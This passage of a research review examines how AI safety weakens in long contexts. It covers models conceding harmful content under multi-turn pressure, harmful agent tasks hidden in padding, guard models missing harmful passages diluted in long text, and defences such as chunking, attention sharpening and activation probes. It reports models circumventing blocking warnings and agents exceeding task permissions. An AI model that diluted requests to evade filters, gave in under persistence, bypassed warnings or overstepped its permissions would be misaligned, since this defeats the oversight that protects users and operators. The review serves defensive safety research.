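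The researchers acknowledge that scoring the full conversation may influence the labels. They mention comparing this with scoring each turn separately, but give no result. The labels on the user's messages are weak evidence against such an influence. If a hostile conversation made the judge more likely to label any message unsafe, it should have labelled the user's messages unsafe more often as time went on, but it did so less often. The evidence is weak because a guard model may treat requests and replies differently.

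The study lacks a control set of harmless conversations. If the simulated user had also spent a hundred messages asking ordinary health questions, the share of replies labelled unsafe would show the guard model's false alarm rate at each point in the conversation. Without that control, a reader can't tell whether a safe share of 22% means that 78% of the replies were dangerous. This matters most for the medical request, because the line between general information and advice that needs a doctor is blurred. By the sixth reply, all three models had lower safety scores on the medical request than on the weapons one. The models may have been more willing to help with the medical request, or the guard model may have been stricter about it.

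The choice of models and requests also limits the result. All three models are small by current standards, and Llama 3.2 dates from 2024. Two requests cannot represent every kind of harm, and Salmani and Lewis present their work as a proof of concept and do not estimate how common the decline is. They do show convincingly that a model can score well on its first reply and badly five replies later. The other copy of the model produced this decline just by continuing the conversation, without an optimised attack.

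### Length without pressure

In those conversations, the number of messages, the amount of text, the user's insistence and the model's concessions all grew together. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) isolated the amount of text in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave models a single harmful task surrounded by up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and did not repeat the request or argue with refusals.

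The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model works as an agent with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. It has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures were more likely to come from the padding than from the task's difficulty. They also ran harmless tasks. They measured how much of each task the agent completed and how often it refused. The models that judged the results ignored the padding, which avoids the uncertainty about what Llama Guard read.

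As the context grew, refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to roughly 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it neared its context limit. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout, though the researchers tested it only up to 150,000 tokens.

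Grok 4 Fast's refusals dropped, but its ability collapsed at the same time. Its score on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, although its developer advertises a context of 2 million. An agent in that state may agree to commit fraud and then fail to do it. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% on harmless tasks, and to about a third of its original level on harmful ones. Increased refusals and lost ability together explain the drop on harmful tasks quite well. The share of tasks it didn't refuse went from about 95% to 60%, and halving the success rate on those gives just under a third of the original score.

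GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are therefore not clearly a safety gain. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A model might refuse because it has lost track of the task, and a refusal count doesn't distinguish that from refusing because it recognises harm. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000, while its ability continued to decline.

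A late refusal also protects less than an early one, because the agent may already have gathered information for the harmful task. A small share of the refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool. This share was larger in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A single refusal rate does not distinguish these delayed refusals from immediate ones.

The results depended on the kind of padding and its position. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related encyclopedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Gamage's tool descriptions likewise interfered more than neutral filler. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. In a long chatbot conversation, the old text usually comes before the new request, so the most dramatic results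 come from the less realistic arrangement.

There are two other reasons not to compare the four models too closely. The researchers reached three of them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and could not rule out that a provider's filter caused some refusals. They also judged GPT-5 differently. It often declined by offering a harmless alternative, which the usual judge, GPT-4.1-nano, failed to count as a refusal, so they switched to GPT-4o with stricter instructions.

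Even so, the two studies together suggest that length is probably not the main cause of the early decline under pressure. If messages in Salmani and Lewis's conversations averaged 300 tokens, which is only a guess, the sixth reply came within the first 4,000 tokens. By then the average safe share had halved. In the padding study, Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to fall only after 5,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's began to rise even later. The studies used different models, so this is not a clean comparison. A clean one would test the same model in two conversations with the same number of tokens, one with a hundred harmless messages followed by a single harmful request, and the other with a hundred messages of persistence.

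### How training can fail to carry over

One explanation is that developers have mostly trained refusals on short, single requests and graded each reply in isolation, as Salmani and Lewis point out. A model trained this way has had much more practice declining a harmful request at the start of a conversation than declining it for the thirtieth time, after half-answering it twice. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the effects of padding, which is that models are trained mostly on short texts and have not learned to handle long ones. They add that differences in safety training could explain why their models' refusals moved in opposite directions.

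Models also learn from the context itself, by continuing patterns in the earlier text. For example, a user can show a model three translated sentences and get a fourth in the same style. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a long series of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could weaken a model's refusals, and that more examples had a stronger effect. A persistent user can cause something similar without supplying any examples, because each time the model gives in, its reply becomes another example of compliance.

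This should also work in the other direction. A model that has refused five times has five refusals to copy, so a conversation that starts well ought to become more stable. If so, the first few replies would matter far more than the fiftieth, and the average safe share would obscure a split between conversations that held firm from early on and those that gave way and stayed that way. The simple calculation with fixed chances already assumes a mild form of this.

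A closely related idea is that the model stays consistent with its earlier concessions, but this idea also involves the user's influence. Salmani and Lewis cite earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt positions that a user puts forward. After a partial answer, the next detail adds only a little to what the model has already accepted, whereas answering the full request at the outset would have been a large step. Repetition may also make the user's goal more prominent in the context. The model has learned both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and each new request could add weight to helpfulness.

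The experiments of Salmani and Lewis do not separate these mechanisms, but researchers could do so by editing the conversation history, as Chen did with summaries. They could take a conversation in which the model gave in, replace its concessions with refusals, and have it answer the latest message again. If the model now refuses, its own earlier replies had led it to comply. If it still complies, the user's repeated requests or the length of the text are more likely causes, and training on longer conversations looks like the better remedy.

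### Developers' tests of newer models

The small open models may be a poor guide to the systems most people use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, having trained it with new methods meant to make it resist jailbreaks, including over longer interactions. The company tested the model against automated attackers that could read its answers and change their approach over several turns. The test left out production filters, so it measured only the model's trained refusals. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on the score, which depended on whether a reply could meaningfully help with something harmful. The attackers were also quite different from those used in its training, so it is less likely that the model had only learned to recognise familiar attacks.

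This is encouraging for trained refusals, but OpenAI's scores measure resistance to repeated attempts. They do not show whether the tenth reply within one attempt is weaker than the first, which is the question Salmani and Lewis asked.

A second test comes closer to a long conversation with an ordinary person. OpenAI simulated extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with users designed to be realistic but difficult. Each conversation developed in response to what the model wrote, and OpenAI scored every assistant message instead of only the last, as it does in its standard tests. GPT-6 Astra had a higher share of safe messages than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. However, an average over all messages can hide a late decline, because a model that makes ten mistakes scattered across 50 replies gets the same 80% as one that fails in each of the last ten.

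OpenAI varied the number of tasks in a test of dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent carried out a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same workspace. Its permissions often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to work out the new limits from records and earlier decisions. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. None had severe consequences.

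If every task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would grow to about 14% over twelve. The observed rate is higher, which may mean that later tasks were riskier, though the number of runs was modest and the gap could be due to chance. An explicit reasoning budget improved the model's result in the longer version. The violations involved an agent exceeding the limits of its job rather than complying with harmful requests, so they are evidence about trained judgment in general more than about refusals.

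Increasing the time budget alone did not have this effect. In another test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year and checked whether it tried to get around a warning that blocked its work. It did so in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest. The model used less of its simulated time in the one-year setting, so the slightly lower figure may reflect less effort rather than greater compliance with warnings. Simulated time can pass without adding much to the context, whereas the chained tasks added new work and new limits at every step.

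Anthropic's results show no steady improvement from one model to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well over multiple turns as Opus 4.8. It did better in a new multi-turn test on election integrity, but its answers in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than the company wanted. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. Single-turn and multi-turn performance can evidently change separately, so both need to be tested.

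Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with and without the safety instructions it receives on the company's website, claude.ai. The instructions improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, even though the model already had extensive safety training. Prompt rules can become less effective over a long session, and the comparison does not show whether the added protection shrinks as the conversation grows.

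Trained refusals can also change considerably between versions of a model. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early version with the biological filters switched off. This version rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening, unlike earlier models tested the same way (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The tests did not cover long conversations, but they allow a direct comparison between training and added safeguards. Every version that SecureBio tested with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, even while the trained refusal was largely missing.

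## Fifteen guard models reading longer and longer text

A filter judges each text afresh, so it can't be swayed by its own earlier concessions or drift out of a persona. But if it reads the full history of a long conversation, a harmful request that was the whole input on turn 1 may be a few lines among thousands by turn 80. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how well guard models find such a passage as the text around it grows. The models they tested include Llama Guard 4, which Salmani and Lewis used to judge every reply in their experiment.

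### A harmful passage in encyclopedia text

The researchers collected about 15,200 short passages from 17 public test sets for guard models. Each passage is a user prompt or a reply, labeled safe or unsafe. They placed each one at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between in text from English Wikipedia, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words, in eight sizes. Because the Wikipedia text is harmless, the combined text should get the same verdict as the passage. To make sure it was harmless, they first ran the Wikipedia text through several guard models and discarded every piece that any of them flagged.

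Each passage appears at one length but in two backgrounds, random articles and articles on a related topic. This gives 30,400 texts, with 2,200 harmful ones at each length. The researchers tested 13 open-weight guard models on them. Alibaba's two Qwen3Guard models can also answer "controversial", so the researchers scored each twice, counting that answer first as unsafe (strict) and then as safe (loose), which makes 15 configurations in total. For some of these, the table shows unsafe recall, the share of harmful texts labeled unsafe (100% minus the miss rate).

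| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 16,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
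| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% |

The average share of harmful texts caught fell by 50 percentage points. WildGuard caught 1,900 of its 2,200 harmful texts at the shortest length and two at the longest. Meta's Llama Guard 4 started much lower, at 56%, and dropped to 25% by 1,000 words, about two pages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard declined least, by 15 points, mostly between 16,000 and 32,000 words. More than half of the average decline came within the first 4,000 words, so a pasted report or a few long replies would be enough to cause it.

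Safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a guard lets through, barely changed on average, rising from 87% to 88%. It rose in 11 configurations, where the guards became more lenient towards all texts, and fell in the other four, mainly because the guards more often failed to give a readable verdict. At 32,000 words, WildGuard's output was unreadable in 40% of cases and that of NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V3 in 36%. Chen and colleagues counted these outputs as errors, so they are misses on harmful texts and false alarms on harmless ones. An operator who blocked every text without a readable verdict would catch some of the harmful texts that WildGuard missed, but would also block many harmless ones.

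### Dilution or length

A harmful passage of 100 words makes up 40% of a 250-word text but 0.3% of a 32,000-word text. The second text is 128 times longer and the harmful share is 128 times smaller, so either change could explain the misses. Length alone might make guard models less accurate because developers train them almost entirely on short texts, or because the text approaches the limit of what the model can read.

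To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues built a control in which the harmful passage repeats until it fills the space. A 100-word passage appears 320 times in a 32,000-word text, so the harmful share is 100% at every length. Averaged over the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard on its strict setting, recall fell from 85% to 68% in the control and from 76% to 25% with the Wikipedia text. Recall therefore fell 18 points with length alone and 51 points with length and dilution together.

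The 320 copies in the control give a guard many chances to detect the harm, while the main test gives it only one, so the 18 points may understate the effect of length. But no guard has been trained on text that repeats hundreds of times, and the unusual input may have caused some of the errors. The comparison supports dilution as the larger cause, but the exact split is uncertain.

Limits on input length also explain some of the worst results. ShieldGemma is built on Google's Gemma 2, which handles about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, so its score of zero at 16,000 words is unsurprising. But it also missed 93% of the harmful texts at 4,000 words, which is well within that limit.

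### From attention to verdict

A guard model writes its verdict as the next token after the text, so its attention weights at that point determine how much each part of the text contributes. Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six of the guards. Between the shortest and the longest texts, the harmful passage's total weight fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value, while the weight on the Wikipedia text rose. In the control, the passage's weight went up. If every word had equal weight, the passage's share would have fallen by a factor of 128, so the guards clearly do pick out harmful passages, but there is so much surrounding text that it still draws weight away from them.

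A small calculation shows how. Suppose a passage has k words, the text around it has m words, and the guard gives each word of the passage r times the weight of an ordinary word. The passage's share of the attention is then

r × k / (r × k + m).

With k = 100 and an invented advantage of r = 20, the share is 93% in a text of 250 words and 6% in a text of 32,000 words. The guard distinguishes the passage from its surroundings equally well in both cases.

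Training can raise r, but only so far. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that standard attention must spread out as the input grows. The model gives every token a score, and the token's weight is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token among n can have a weight above

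e^δ / n.

When the researchers ran two Gemma models on a file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged just under 6, so in a typical attention head one token could get at most about 300 times an equal share of attention. But δ varied widely across heads, and the largest value was almost 33, which is so high that the limit has no practical effect on texts of any realistic length.

This fits another of Chen and colleagues' findings, that the 5% of heads that paid most attention to the harmful passage supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers. They already exist in the general-purpose models from which developers make guards, and guard training mainly strengthens them.

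Before a guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a score for each of the two answers. The margin is the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score, and the guard answers "unsafe" when the margin is above zero. In all six guards, the average margin on harmful texts was smaller at 32,000 words than at 250, and in several guards the margin fell below zero for many of these texts. The control had no consistent drop. A plainly dangerous passage starts with a large margin and can lose much of it before it falls below zero, which may be why dilution changes the verdict on some harmful texts long before others.

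Attention, margin and recall also moved together across the six guards and eight lengths after the researchers corrected for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The second correlation is unsurprising because the margin determines the verdict. Chen and colleagues do not treat either correlation as proof of causation.

The experiments on the guards' attention are better evidence. On texts of 8,000 words or more, the six guards caught 48% of the harmful ones. They caught 70% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the guard's instructions. When the researchers hid the passage and left an equal amount of Wikipedia text visible, the guards still flagged 24%, which is odd because the visible text was harmless. That text may have carried traces of the hidden passage, or the guards may flag some harmless text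 anyway. If they do, part of their recall on long texts isn't real detection.

Multiplying attention to the passage by eight in only the specialised heads raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. The specialised heads therefore matter, but their weak attention to the passage explains only part of the loss of recall.

### Reading the text in pieces

If the harmful passage is too small a part of the text, the obvious remedy is to give the guard less text at a time. Chen and colleagues cut each text into chunks, ran the guard on each chunk, and called the whole text unsafe if the guard flagged any chunk. In a 256-word chunk, a 100-word passage makes up 39% of the input, however long the full text is.

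F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) and is high only if both are high. On 32,000-word texts, the six guards averaged an F1 of 40% when given the whole text and 78% when given it in 256-word chunks. On 250-word texts, chunking made the guards slightly worse.

Checking text in chunks raises more false alarms, because they add up over chunks as they do over turns. The table shows the six guards' average false alarm rate by chunk size.

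| Length of text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 22% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 4,000 words | 44% | 35% | 28% | 22% |
| 32,000 words | 75% | 58% | 45% | 35% |

These rates are far higher than an operator would accept in a chatbot, partly because many of the safe passages come from collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous. With 256-word chunks, that accounts for most of the 14% at the shortest length. The rise to 45% comes from the other 127 chunks, which contain mostly Wikipedia text. If each of them has a 0.35% chance of a false alarm, independently of the rest, the overall rate is

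1 − 0.858 × 0.9965^127 ≈ 45%.

Ordinary chats would probably cause more false alarms, since the researchers had already removed the Wikipedia passages that guard models found suspicious.

To limit the damage, Chen and colleagues chose the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply, using settings they had fitted on other passages. The guard read the whole text first, and if it judged the text "unsafe", that verdict was final. On new passages of all lengths, this raised the average F1 from 65% to 82%, which implies that recall rose from just over half to more than 80%. The false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 29%. At 32,000 words, the guards processed almost three times as many tokens as before.

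The benefit depended on the guard. Over five test sets, NemotronGuard V3 improved by an average of 40 points and Qwen3Guard by under 2, while PolyGuard did not improve. Two of these test sets contain only attacks, so they do not measure false alarms, and a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

Some software already checks text in pieces. The developer RageAgainstThePixel's client for OpenAI's moderation service splits long input into overlapping chunks and stops at the first one that the service flags. Without the overlap, a cut could divide a harmful passage between two chunks that each look harmless. Chen and colleagues' chunks did not overlap.

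### Sharpening a few attention heads

The other repair keeps the text whole and changes how the guard reads it. In the specialised heads, Chen and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature below 1 before turning them into weights, which widens the gaps between tokens' weights. A temperature of 0.5 squares every ratio between weights, so the advantage of r = 20 in the earlier example becomes 400, and the passage's share in a text of 32,000 words rises from 6% to 56%.

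The gain was smaller in the real guards. At 32,000 words, the best setting used a temperature of 0.5 in 10% of the heads and raised the average F1 from 40% to 56%. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads reached only 49%. Extreme sharpening makes a head concentrate on whichever token scores highest, and that token may not be the harmful one. Veličković and colleagues warn of the same problem. Their proof also implies that lowering the temperature delays dilution but can't prevent it in long enough texts unless the temperature is zero.

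With settings chosen by length, sharpening raised F1 across all lengths to 76%, compared with 82% for chunking. It caused fewer false alarms than chunking, at 22%, and needed at most 1.8 times the original number of tokens. On two other test sets of long replies, sharpening reduced false alarms from 26% to 20% and from 25% to 16%. But it requires access to the guard's internals, so a company that rents a closed moderation service can't use it.

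### Inserted passages and real conversations

Chats rarely contain a harmful paragraph in the middle of an encyclopedia article, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the background mattered by inserting 800 of their passages into real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia. As the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the six guards' average recall fell from 69% to 27% in the conversations, from 84% to 49% in code and from 72% to 39% in Chinese text. Each figure rests on only 50 harmful passages, but the decline is large in all three settings, so it isn't limited to encyclopedia articles.

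The passages were still unrelated to the conversations around them. The test also put all the text into a single prompt or reply, whereas a chatbot's filter can usually tell one message from the next. Some classifiers judge the latest turn and use the earlier ones as context (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026, *Conf-Guard*). Message boundaries may help such a classifier find the part it has to judge. LongGuard's results therefore apply most directly to long pasted documents, long replies and filters that treat the history as one block.

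These results apply least to the conversations in Salmani and Lewis, where the user pursued a harmful goal throughout. Harmful text filled much of the context, so little harmless text diluted it. The risk is greatest in a long, harmless working session that contains one dangerous request.

The guards also caught more passages at the start or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, the gap grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. Better detection at the end helps a filter that reads the whole history, because the newest message comes last. However, recall for passages at the very end of a prompt fell from 55% at 16,000 words to 31% at 32,000.

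Harmful replies may be easier to catch than the test suggests, because in most of them the harm is not hidden halfway through. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores a reply token by token as the model writes it. Of the unsafe replies it detected in standard tests, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. But scoring a reply as it is written does not help if the guard misses harm that comes late. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which also scores text as it arrives, fell from 85% to 18% on its strict setting in LongGuard's test.

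Chatbots often look up documents and add them to the user's question, which surrounds the request with harmless text. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five guards 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia excerpts. The verdict changed in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions.

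One excerpt hurt the guards' performance almost as much as ten did, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. Dilution can explain part of this pattern. Adding one 180-word excerpt to a 20-word question cuts the question's share of the text from 100% to 10%, while nine more excerpts only cut it to about 1%. But in LongGuard, recall kept falling well beyond that point. One possible reason for the difference is that She and colleagues put the question and its documents in a fixed template, which may have shown the guards where to look.

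With the excerpts added, the guards also raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. She and colleagues suggest that guards associate informative, harmless text with safety. If they are right, the surrounding text draws attention away from a harmful passage and also makes guards more likely to judge the whole text harmless. This would also explain why 11 of LongGuard's configurations passed more harmless texts as length increased.

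### Prompts that were long to begin with

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard, a filter that needs no training, on prompts that were already long rather than lengthened with inserted passages. The filter stores a small language model's internal activity on 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts. For a new prompt, it uses the activity at the last token to find the 13 most similar examples in each of nine layers, then takes a vote among them. A second branch compares sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, but uses only the first 256 tokens. The filter then favours the more confident branch.

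Ronchetti measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across two small models, the branch that reads internal activity averaged 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000. The complete filter fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, because the embedding branch's score dropped little.

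Long prompts were a problem because a model's internal activity at the last token changes with the length of the text. All 100 stored examples were short, so long prompts looked unlike any of them, whether harmful or not. This cause was mostly different from the one in LongGuard. The harmful topic in these prompts usually ran through the whole text, and the first, middle and last 256 tokens each contained enough of it for the embedding branch to do well.

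Ronchetti therefore added a second set of long examples and used it for every prompt above 256 tokens. This raised the internal-activity branch from 0.55 to 0.72 and the complete filter from 0.72 to 0.89, which is better than its original score on short prompts. Next, he had the internal-activity branch score the text at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which brought that branch to 0.83. Some dilution was evidently present as well. (The activation probes that Google built for Gemini address dilution in a similar place, in the way they pool the scores of individual tokens.)

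The audit covers one fairly weak filter and a few hundred prompts at each length, and a ranking score like AUROC does not give a miss rate. Even so, the audit suggests that training on long texts, an inexpensive fix that LongGuard did not test, might considerably improve guard models that learned mostly from short ones. Chen and colleagues considered only methods that need no training.

### What no single chunk contains

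Chunking assumes that at least one piece of the text is recognisably harmful by itself. The equivalent assumption fails in Ronchetti's second test, where the filter had to judge whether a document supported an answer given at the end of the prompt. For documents of more than 1,000 tokens, scoring the text at intervals lowered the internal-activity branch's performance from 0.61 to 0.56. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is a clear reason to expect no gain. All the readings except the last were taken before the answer appeared, so they couldn't reflect whether the document supported it.

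The same difficulty arises when a reply makes sense only with its question, which is the case Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier to handle. A chunked filter could attach the question to every piece of the reply, but this is harder when the relevant message came 40 turns earlier and nobody knows which one it was. Chunking also removes context that would show a passage is harmless. For example, a threat in a novel looks like a real threat when the guard model is given only that page.

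No chunk size helps if the harm lies only in the combination of turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) addresses this problem.

Two newer designs examine parts of a text separately and then consider how they relate. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) identifies how the segments of a long reply connect, for example whether one elaborates on another, and uses these relations to combine the guard's scores for the segments. This improved detection and, unlike simple chunking, also reduced false alarms. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for whole conversations that converts each turn into a compact representation, compares the turns, and returns to the details of a turn when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector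 reached an F1 of 94%, 7 points above Claude Opus 4.7, with half as many false alarms.

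## Google's activation probes for Gemini

A guard model has to read a conversation from scratch, even though the chatbot has already read it. As the chatbot processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, that reflect what the token means given all the text before it. An activation probe reuses these numbers, so it adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to check every prompt with a language model.

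Google's researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the probes that Google has deployed on Gemini. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers ask similar questions. The probes also have to work on very long text, since Gemini accepts about a million tokens.

### From activations to a score

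A probe computes a score s(j) from the activations at token j in a layer halfway through the model. The score is higher the more the text at that point resembles an attack. In the simplest probe, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labeled examples. Most of the others first pass the activations through a small neural network.

A prompt of n tokens therefore has n scores, which the probe must pool into one before comparing it with a threshold. The obvious method is to average them:

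(s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)) / n.

An attention probe also learns how much each token should count. It gives token j a weight a(j), the exponential of a second score learned in training, and takes the weighted average:

(a(1)s(1) + … + a(n)s(n)) / (a(1) + … + a(n)).

A third method ignores everything except the highest score:

max(s(1), …, s(n)).

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines the last two methods. It computes the weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. For the run that ends at token t, the average is

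m(t) = (a(t−9)s(t−9) + … + a(t)s(t)) / (a(t−9) + … + a(t)),

and the final score is the largest m(t). The full designs do several such calculations side by side, each with its own learned weights (a "head"), and combine the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary token scores −1, a harmful token scores 19, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, ten of them harmful, the average is (190 − 90) / 100 = 1, and the probe flags it. If the same ten tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is (190 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.98, and the probe misses them. That score is almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt. LongGuard found the same dilution in guard models.

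The averaging probe in this example catches the request only if fewer than 190 ordinary tokens surround it. If an attention probe gives harmful tokens 20 times the weight of ordinary ones, the limit rises to 3,800 tokens. But to catch the request in a 900,000-token prompt, it would have to give them more than 4,700 times the weight. The maximum token score is 19 at any prompt length, and so is the highest ten-token average if the harmful tokens are next to each other.

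None of these methods requires the probe to reprocess earlier text. For example, an attention probe can keep running totals of its numerator and denominator and add to both with each new token. A guard model that processes the full history at every turn has more text to process each time, unless it can reuse stored computation from earlier turns.

### Long prompts and escalating conversations

The researchers built their long prompts by attaching short requests to whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, or roughly 675,000 words. They built the attack prompts similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

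They also generated multi-turn attacks, which begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and escalate to openly malicious requests. The harmless counterparts are security conversations that develop in a similar way but never turn malicious.

For comparison, three Gemini models classified the same prompts from their text. The table shows how often each filter missed an attack or flagged something harmless. The running-average probe is based on earlier work at Anthropic. At each token, it averages the new token's score with the previous running score, and it keeps the highest result.

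| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Attention probe, trained on short text | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long text | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% | 10% |
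| Running-average probe | 11% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 27% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 21% | 0.2% | 13% |

The filters performed fairly similarly on short attacks. On long ones, the averaging probe missed almost everything, as the invented example would suggest, and the attention probe trained on short text was not much better. Flash Lite, a language model that reads the text itself, missed more than half of the long attacks. The selected probe missed 3%, although it was trained only on short examples.

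Multi-turn attacks were a separate problem from long ones. Adding long examples to the attention probe's training data cut its miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1%, but its miss rate on multi-turn attacks only fell from 36% to 29%. The selected probe had a similar weakness, missing 26% of multi-turn attacks compared with Flash's 14%.

The probes may miss multi-turn attacks partly because the training set had only 41 of them, compared with 1,928 short attacks, so a probe had little chance to learn how a conversation escalates. They may also miss them because a late request can be short and refer back to earlier turns. The activations carry some of that earlier context, but perhaps not enough for a probe to recognize the goal. These conversations do become openly malicious, so the misses can't be explained by harm that appears only when the messages are combined.

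Flash may do better on multi-turn attacks partly because it is more likely to flag any conversation about security. It flagged 20% of the harmless ones, while the selected probe flagged 11%. This comparison is rough because the percentages fit a sample of just 61 conversations, of which Flash would have flagged 12 and the probe 7.

The gap between the selected probe and Flash on long attacks is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with the probe missing 7 of 231 long attacks and Flash missing 14, but the paper's appendix lists more than 231. The researchers also chose this probe after seeing the test results, which may make it look slightly better than it is. These doubts hardly affect the contrast with the averaging probe, which caught only two of the long attacks.

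The miss rates also depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set it with short prompts, using a rule that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Under an earlier version of the rule, which used a weight of fifty instead of ten, the selected design missed 10% of long attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones, and flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts.

The long prompts were single requests with a lot of code attached. A real working session can have hundreds of turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the researchers did not test that combination.

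### The price of taking the maximum

Extra text can't dilute a maximum score, but it can raise it, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, as it does with turns and chunks. Suppose a probe falsely flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts. If its errors were independent from one 1,000-token stretch to the next, it would flag about 99.99% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. To bring this down to 1%, its false alarm rate per stretch would have to be about 0.001%.

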